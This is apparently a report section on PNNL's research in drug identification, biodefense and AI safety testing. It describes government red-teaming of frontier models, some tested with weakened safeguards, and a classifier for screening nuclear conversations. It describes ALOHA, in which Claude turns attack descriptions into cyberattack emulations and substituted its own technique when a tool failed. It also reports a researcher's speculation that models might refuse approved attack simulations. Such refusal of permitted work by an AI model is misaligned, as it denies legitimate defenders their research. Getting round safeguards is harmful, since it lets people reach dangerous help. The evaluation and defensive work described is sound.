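A 3 percent error is also large compared with the differences instruments can now measure. According to PNNL, the best ion mobility devices can separate ions whose mobilities differ by a few parts per million, and 3 percent is 30,000 parts per million. A chemist may therefore see that two isomers differ but be unable to predict which is which.

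*Introducing Identification Probability* (Metz, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of correctly identifying a compound as 1/N, where N is the number of compounds in a database that fit the measurements. If 20 compounds fit the measured mass, the probability is 5 percent. If only four of those also fit the measured collision cross section, it rises to 25 percent.

The formula treats all matches as equally likely and assumes that the database contains the right compound. Adding predicted compounds makes it more likely that the right one is there but also tends to increase N, so the measurements and predictions must then become more precise to compensate. *Assessing the Impact of Measurement Precision on Metabolite Identification Probability* (Chang, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to calculate how much precision a given set of compounds requires.

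### Fentanyls and nitazenes

Illegal drug makers exploit incomplete libraries by selling new forms of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. PNNL's *Researchers Develop High-Tech Methods to Stem the Flow of Fentanyl* (2024) says billions of forms are possible. By March 2022, according to PNNL, m/q researchers had generated nearly 800 billion candidates by computer, aiming to assess the risk of each and predict which ones police might encounter.

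In 2024 a team led by PNNL chemist Adam Hollerbach published two studies of real samples. They connected SLIM to an Orbitrap, a commercial high-resolution mass spectrometer, so they could measure an ion's shape, mass and fragments together.

In *Identification of Unique Fragmentation Patterns of Fentanyl Analog Protomers*, Hollerbach, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) tested nine fentanyls. Each produced at least two peaks in ion mobility measurements, a pattern Maggie Tam had reported earlier. The peaks came from protomers, copies of the same molecule that carry an extra proton in different places. The team found that the two forms also broke apart differently, which is unusual, and that both peaks appeared only when water was present. Chemists could use these features to recognise a fentanyl that is not in any reference library.

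Hollerbach, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 14 nitazenes, another class of synthetic opioids, in *Elucidating the Gas-Phase Behavior of Nitazene Analog Protomers*. They found signals that marked all 14 as nitazenes and worked out the structures of nine from the measurements alone. They could sort the other five into two groups of very similar molecules, but could not tell the molecules within each group apart.

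Chemists found the patterns in these laboratory measurements, and PNNL does not credit AI with any of the identifications. The initiative's larger aim is to predict the measurements of drugs that nobody has yet tested, and AI would matter more for that.

Nine fentanyls are also a small sample of the billions that are possible. Even if the team had picked them at random, finding the pattern in all nine would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 28 percent of fentanyls lack it. Tam's earlier results make such a high failure rate less likely. A forensic laboratory would also need to know how often harmless substances produce the same pattern, since false alarms can outnumber real detections when a threat is rare.

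The equipment is largely custom-built and takes about an hour per sample, so PNNL considers it too slow and expensive for emergency responders. The researchers think forensic toxicology laboratories could use similar systems. In June 2025 PNNL announced a contactless system for detecting fentanyl and other drugs.

### Judging an organism by its effects

Threat-agnostic biodefense means judging a biological agent by what it does to its host instead of by matching it to a list of known agents. Investigators would assess whether an organism or toxin is harmful, and how harmful, before identifying it. The approach could apply to a natural virus or an engineered one.

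The epidemiologist Karen Taylor has led this research at PNNL under the name Biorisk Beyond the List. In PNNL's *Rethinking the Defense Against Unknown Biothreats* (2022), she argues that there may be endless kinds of pathogen but only a limited number of ways to attack a host. For example, many must attach to a cell and enter it. Taylor compares this approach to broad-spectrum antibiotics, which doctors can prescribe without knowing which bacterium is responsible. Antibiotics show that shared features can be useful, but the comparison is optimistic because no existing drug works as broadly against viruses.

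In a 2021 paper, PNNL's Owen Leiser and colleagues gave the name "bioagent-agnostic signatures" to the evidence that investigators would look for. A signature is a set of biological markers that reliably shows the effects of infection or poisoning, even if nobody knows the cause. Lin and colleagues, who work at PNNL and the University of Texas at El Paso, concentrate on the human immune system as the sensor. They want to combine several kinds of data:

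- genetic material, which shows what an organism might be able to do
- RNA and proteins, which show which processes are active
- metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use
- the types of immune cell present and the markers they carry

A single measurement is too ambiguous to identify an infection, because a sign such as inflammation can also result from cancer or an autoimmune disease. Machine learning could search the combined data for patterns that many infections share, then look for the same patterns in people with an unknown illness. Lin and colleagues say the models would need high precision, so that most alarms are genuine, and high recall, so that they catch most real cases. They would also have to analyse new data continuously without needing enormous computing power.

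This is a research proposal, and Lin and colleagues did not build or test a signature. In PNNL's *Connecting Computational and Systems Biology for Biodefense* (2024), Lin said the field "may have only just begun" to develop the technology. PNNL still presents the approach as a vision and is seeking research partners for it. Some related tools exist. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded technology that distinguishes harmful from harmless bacteria by how cells respond to them.

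PNNL's researchers want to keep the lists and add the signatures as another line of defence, because comparing a threat with a reference gives better results when the threat is already known.

### Why the signatures are hard to build

Scientists need to know what a normal immune response looks like before they can recognise an abnormal one. Lin and colleagues wrote that no public model of a healthy immune system existed in 2023. For decades, researchers had collected most of their samples from people who were already ill. Lin and colleagues call for studies that follow healthy people over time.

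Measurements also vary between laboratories, and even between colleagues. In an experiment at El Paso, five researchers used the same model of instrument to measure the share of one type of immune cell in an identical sample, three times each. Their results differed widely, although the technique is decades old. As with microscope magnification in the uranium study, a machine-learning model could learn these differences instead of the signs of disease, especially if one laboratory processed all the samples from sick people and another processed all those from healthy people.

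Statistical corrections can remove some of this variation, but they often need manual checking and good records of how each sample was handled. Those records are often incomplete or incompatible. PRIDE, a public database of protein measurements, attaches descriptions to whole studies instead of individual instrument runs, so if the file names are unclear, other scientists may not be able to tell which run came from which sample. Databases also use different identifiers for the same gene or protein.

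Many of the underlying methods also depend on references. Analysts usually identify short pieces of DNA by comparing them with known genomes. Without a reference, they must assemble the pieces from scratch, which is especially difficult when a sample contains many organisms. Newer machines that read longer pieces make this easier, but Lin and colleagues say that the machines' error rates need to fall and that biodefense agencies do not yet use them widely.

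Scientists identifying metabolites face the same shortage of reference spectra as chemists identifying a new drug. Existing methods perform poorly on completely new metabolites and often return many candidates. Better predictions from the m/q Initiative would therefore help identify biological threats as well as chemical ones.

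## How does PNNL test frontier AI models, and how does it use AI in cyber defence?

PNNL belongs to the government's TRAINS Taskforce for testing AI models, but it has said little publicly about what its staff do there. It has said more about its own cyber defence tools, including ALOHA, which uses the AI model Claude to re-create cyberattacks so that defenders can test their protections. PNNL built ALOHA with Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the laboratory now works with a company whose models it may also have to evaluate.

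### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members work together to assess risks and develop ways to evaluate AI models. They also red-team systems, deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm.

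The institute chaired the taskforce. The other founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), a fuller version of the same announcement, lists the ten national laboratories that joined: PNNL, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Sandia and Savannah River.

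In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. TRAINS continued to grow, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

In December 2024, PNNL named Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas as its first representatives on the taskforce (PNNL, 2024). It may have changed its representatives since. Baweja, an applied research psychologist who later co-wrote the reports on AI for nuclear security, said that the taskforce let AI safety experts evaluate models before their release and help work out whether people could use them for harm. Hodas pointed out that organisations often adopt a new technology before they understand its limits.

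### How government testers get access to models

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies, and it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated. The new agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

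Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, or none. A model with its normal safeguards may refuse a question about a chemical weapon even if it could answer correctly, so testers learn little from the refusal about what someone could find out by getting round the safeguards. Testers need to measure the model's ability to answer separately from the strength of its safeguards.

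Evaluators from across government may take part in these tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. PNNL staff could contribute this way, but NIST named no national laboratory when it announced the agreements. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI's role as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with other agencies, including the Department of Energy.

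The evaluations CAISI published in 2026 mostly cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's help. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). It had earlier judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models (CAISI, 2026). NIST's list of CAISI publications describes each one briefly and does not mention PNNL, so it does not show which evaluations, if any, PNNL staff worked on.

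An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing AI models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency helps set the capability threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models up to 30 days before they release them to selected partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

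CAISSI has become less open too. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The halt was not complete, because on 24 November CAISSI released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

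### What the AI Jam could and could not test

PNNL's best-documented trial of frontier models was the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, which took place at nine national laboratories on 28 February 2025. Scientists spent the day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic with questions from their own fields. PNNL's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) says more than 100 researchers took part at PNNL. Their subjects included cybersecurity, the power grid, chemical conversion and soil microbes.

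OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts across the nine sites, or about three questions per scientist and five prompts per question. The models included o3-mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

One participant, Bob Runkle, who manages work on detection systems in PNNL's National Security Directorate, had thought little of earlier AI tools but said the quality of the results stunned him. Hodas said the day "won over a lot of AI skeptics". These reactions may have encouraged staff to use AI, but they do not show how often the models were right or whether the models would help someone cause harm.

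A controlled safety evaluation starts with a defined risk. The testers choose the tasks, the scoring and the comparison in advance. To measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could already do, they might give the same task to two groups of novices and let only one group use the model. If a share p₁ succeeds with the model and a share p₀ succeeds without it, then:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

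If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI Jam had no comparison group. Its participants were also experts, so their experience is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve.

Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), participants chose which of their prompts and answers to share. Laboratory leaders then checked the material for sensitive information, and the AI companies could flag items for removal. This protects secrets, but the remaining examples may not be typical. The companies could also use the approved material to train their models, so those questions would be a poor test of later models, which might have seen the answers.

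DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, avoids this by keeping its 600 chemistry questions private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. These scores measure knowledge and caution under fixed conditions, not practical ability.

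Open-ended trials can reveal uses and failures that a fixed test would miss. *EAIRA* (2025), a method from Argonne for evaluating AI research assistants, includes both: multiple-choice and open questions, controlled "lab-style" experiments, and "field-style" studies of many researchers using a model in their own work. The AI Jam was closest to a field-style study.

PNNL said that a follow-up report would share the findings. No such report appears to be public.

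### The nuclear classifier

NNSA and Anthropic have worked on the risk that someone might use a chatbot to get help with a nuclear weapon. With the national laboratories, they developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company*, reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests, but credited the laboratories as a group and did not name PNNL.

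As with the trade records, most alarms could still be false. If one in every 10,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, and the classifier mislabelled 4 percent of both concerning and harmless conversations, it would flag about 400 harmless conversations for each concerning one. Anthropic would then need further checks to avoid blocking many students and engineers, who have good reasons to ask about nuclear science.

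### Re-creating cyberattacks with ALOHA

After a cyberattack, defenders often receive only a written description of what happened. To check that their new protections would stop the same attack, they can re-create it in a contained test environment, a method called adversary emulation. This may take specialists weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The work is also hard to reuse, because an attack may depend on the victim's particular equipment and software.

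ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation) automates much of the process. An analyst describes the attack in plain English, and Claude turns the description into a detailed sequence of actions. Caldera, open-source software from the nonprofit organisation MITRE, runs the sequence on an isolated test network. ALOHA checks whether each action worked and, if one fails, adjusts the next (Axios, *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense*, 2026). The analyst can then change the defences and run the attack again.

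Loc Truong, a data scientist, leads the project and works with Kristopher Willis, a cybersecurity researcher. They tested ALOHA by having it reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant, at a facility that PNNL manages for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says that ALOHA took three hours and that such a reconstruction would typically take weeks.

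Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* calls this "PNNL's estimate". The estimate compares ALOHA's time in the simulation with the usual time for similar work. Neither organisation describes a trial in which human experts rebuilt the same attack under the same conditions, or says whether the three hours included preparing the tools that the researchers gave Claude in advance. PNNL describes the three hours as the time needed to defend the plant, but Anthropic says it was the time needed to reconstruct the attack. Defenders would still have to design, install and check any repairs.

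In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Willis gave another comparison: a person had needed about 20 to 30 days to turn a ransomware group's leaked manual into a working emulation, and ALOHA could do it in about an hour. This makes a large time saving plausible, but it is an informal account of a different job. A fair trial would have ALOHA and experienced teams reconstruct the same several attacks, then compare their accuracy as well as their time.

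Claude can improvise, which can make its reconstruction of an attack less accurate. During the water plant test, run in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, one of the researchers' prepared tools failed, and Claude switched to another known technique that achieved the same goal. This kept the exercise going without human help, but the result was no longer an exact copy of the original attack. A defence that stops the substitute might not stop the technique that the real attacker used. Anthropic expects models to become more resourceful in this way as they improve.

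A tool that turns a written description into a working attack could also help criminals. In IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries*, Truong said he created ALOHA to help defenders improve security at lower cost. Small organisations could benefit most, since few can afford professional attack simulations. He also said language models might one day refuse to simulate attacks even for approved users, in which case the team would have to work with the models' developers to do the research safely.

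The team would like to make ALOHA open source but has not promised to. Truong told SIGNAL Media that PNNL would first have to show that the software was safe and secure, and that the team might never get permission. A review before release would give PNNL a chance to limit misuse, but the laboratory could not control who used the code once it was public. Willis told Axios that he next wanted ALOHA to turn evidence of a newly discovered software flaw into a working demonstration, so that defenders could judge its severity and test a repair. The same ability would be useful to attackers before organisations had installed the repair, which makes the decision about release more important.

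### Ranking weaknesses with MERU

Large organisations have too many software flaws to fix at once, so they must decide which to fix first. PNNL's MERU (Multimodal Entity Relationship Unification) combines public information about threats with details of the organisation's computers. It stores this information as a graph, a network of linked items. One link might connect a software flaw to a type of attack that exploits it, and another might connect the flaw to the computers that run the affected software. A moderately serious flaw on an important server could then rank above a worse flaw in a program the organisation doesn't use.

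AI extracts information from the databases and predicts missing links. Mahantesh Halappanavar, a chief computer scientist at PNNL, led the research. Joseph Aguayo, the laboratory's deputy chief information security officer, is applying it to PNNL's own network. He wants to use it to identify the 10 things defenders can do today to protect the network.

PNNL's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026) calls the early results promising and says that staff identify the most pressing threats faster, but it gives no figures. The team has presented its work at scientific conferences, and PNNL offers MERU for licensing. Its use on a working network shows that PNNL's security staff see some value in it. They could measure that value by checking how many of the flaws that attackers later exploited had appeared near the top of MERU's list, and whether a simpler ranking by severity would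 have done as well. They could also measure how often MERU predicts links wrongly, since a wrong link could push an urgent flaw down the list.

### Can PNNL judge its partners impartially?

Anthropic argues that neither it nor PNNL could have carried out the ALOHA research alone, because Anthropic supplied the model while PNNL had the expertise and a realistic simulated plant. The argument is even stronger for nuclear risks, since a private company cannot see much of the secret information it would need to recognise a dangerous answer. If laboratories refused to work with AI companies, the government would lose some of its best-qualified testers.

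Financial dependence on AI developers is less of a concern because PNNL paid for the ALOHA research through its own generative AI investment and gets most of its funding from the government. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that federally funded research centres assess frontier models, partly because the centres do not depend on developers for money. Its examples are centres that work with the Defense Department, not Energy Department laboratories like PNNL.

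Controlling access to their models gives the companies more influence. PNNL needs the models for its own research, and CAISI needs the companies' consent to test models before release. A company that disliked a critical report could become less cooperative. The AI Jam's rules went further by letting the companies review publications based on the shared material. Researchers could not link results to a particular model in outside publications unless every participating AI company agreed. These terms may be acceptable for an exploratory event, but in a safety evaluation they could stop the public from learning which model had failed.

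In December 2024, Hodas led the investment that funded ALOHA and also represented PNNL on the taskforce that tests companies' models. This overlap is not evidence of bias, and people who build with a model may be better at finding its faults. PNNL could reduce the risk of bias by assigning different staff to partnerships and evaluations, and by finalizing the scoring rules before a test begins. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that private evaluators face similar doubts about their independence.

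Testers also need independence from politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closer ties to the White House could bring it more influence and money. CAISSI had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials could soften PNNL's findings too if those findings reach the public only through CAISSI.

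Partnerships create security risks even if the testing is fair. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, supports them but warns that sharing data among laboratories, companies and cloud services gives hackers more ways in. In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz argues that attackers will look for the partner with the weakest security. Classified weapons systems run on separate networks, but much of the surrounding research does not. Someone after an AI company's secrets might therefore also obtain nuclear-related information, or the government might mistake the theft for spying on nuclear systems and overreact.

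Wentz's examples come from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. PNNL faces a related risk because its staff lead the work to connect commercial cloud services to the American Science Cloud. Wentz recommends strict approval and identity checks for everyone who joins that platform, and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories.
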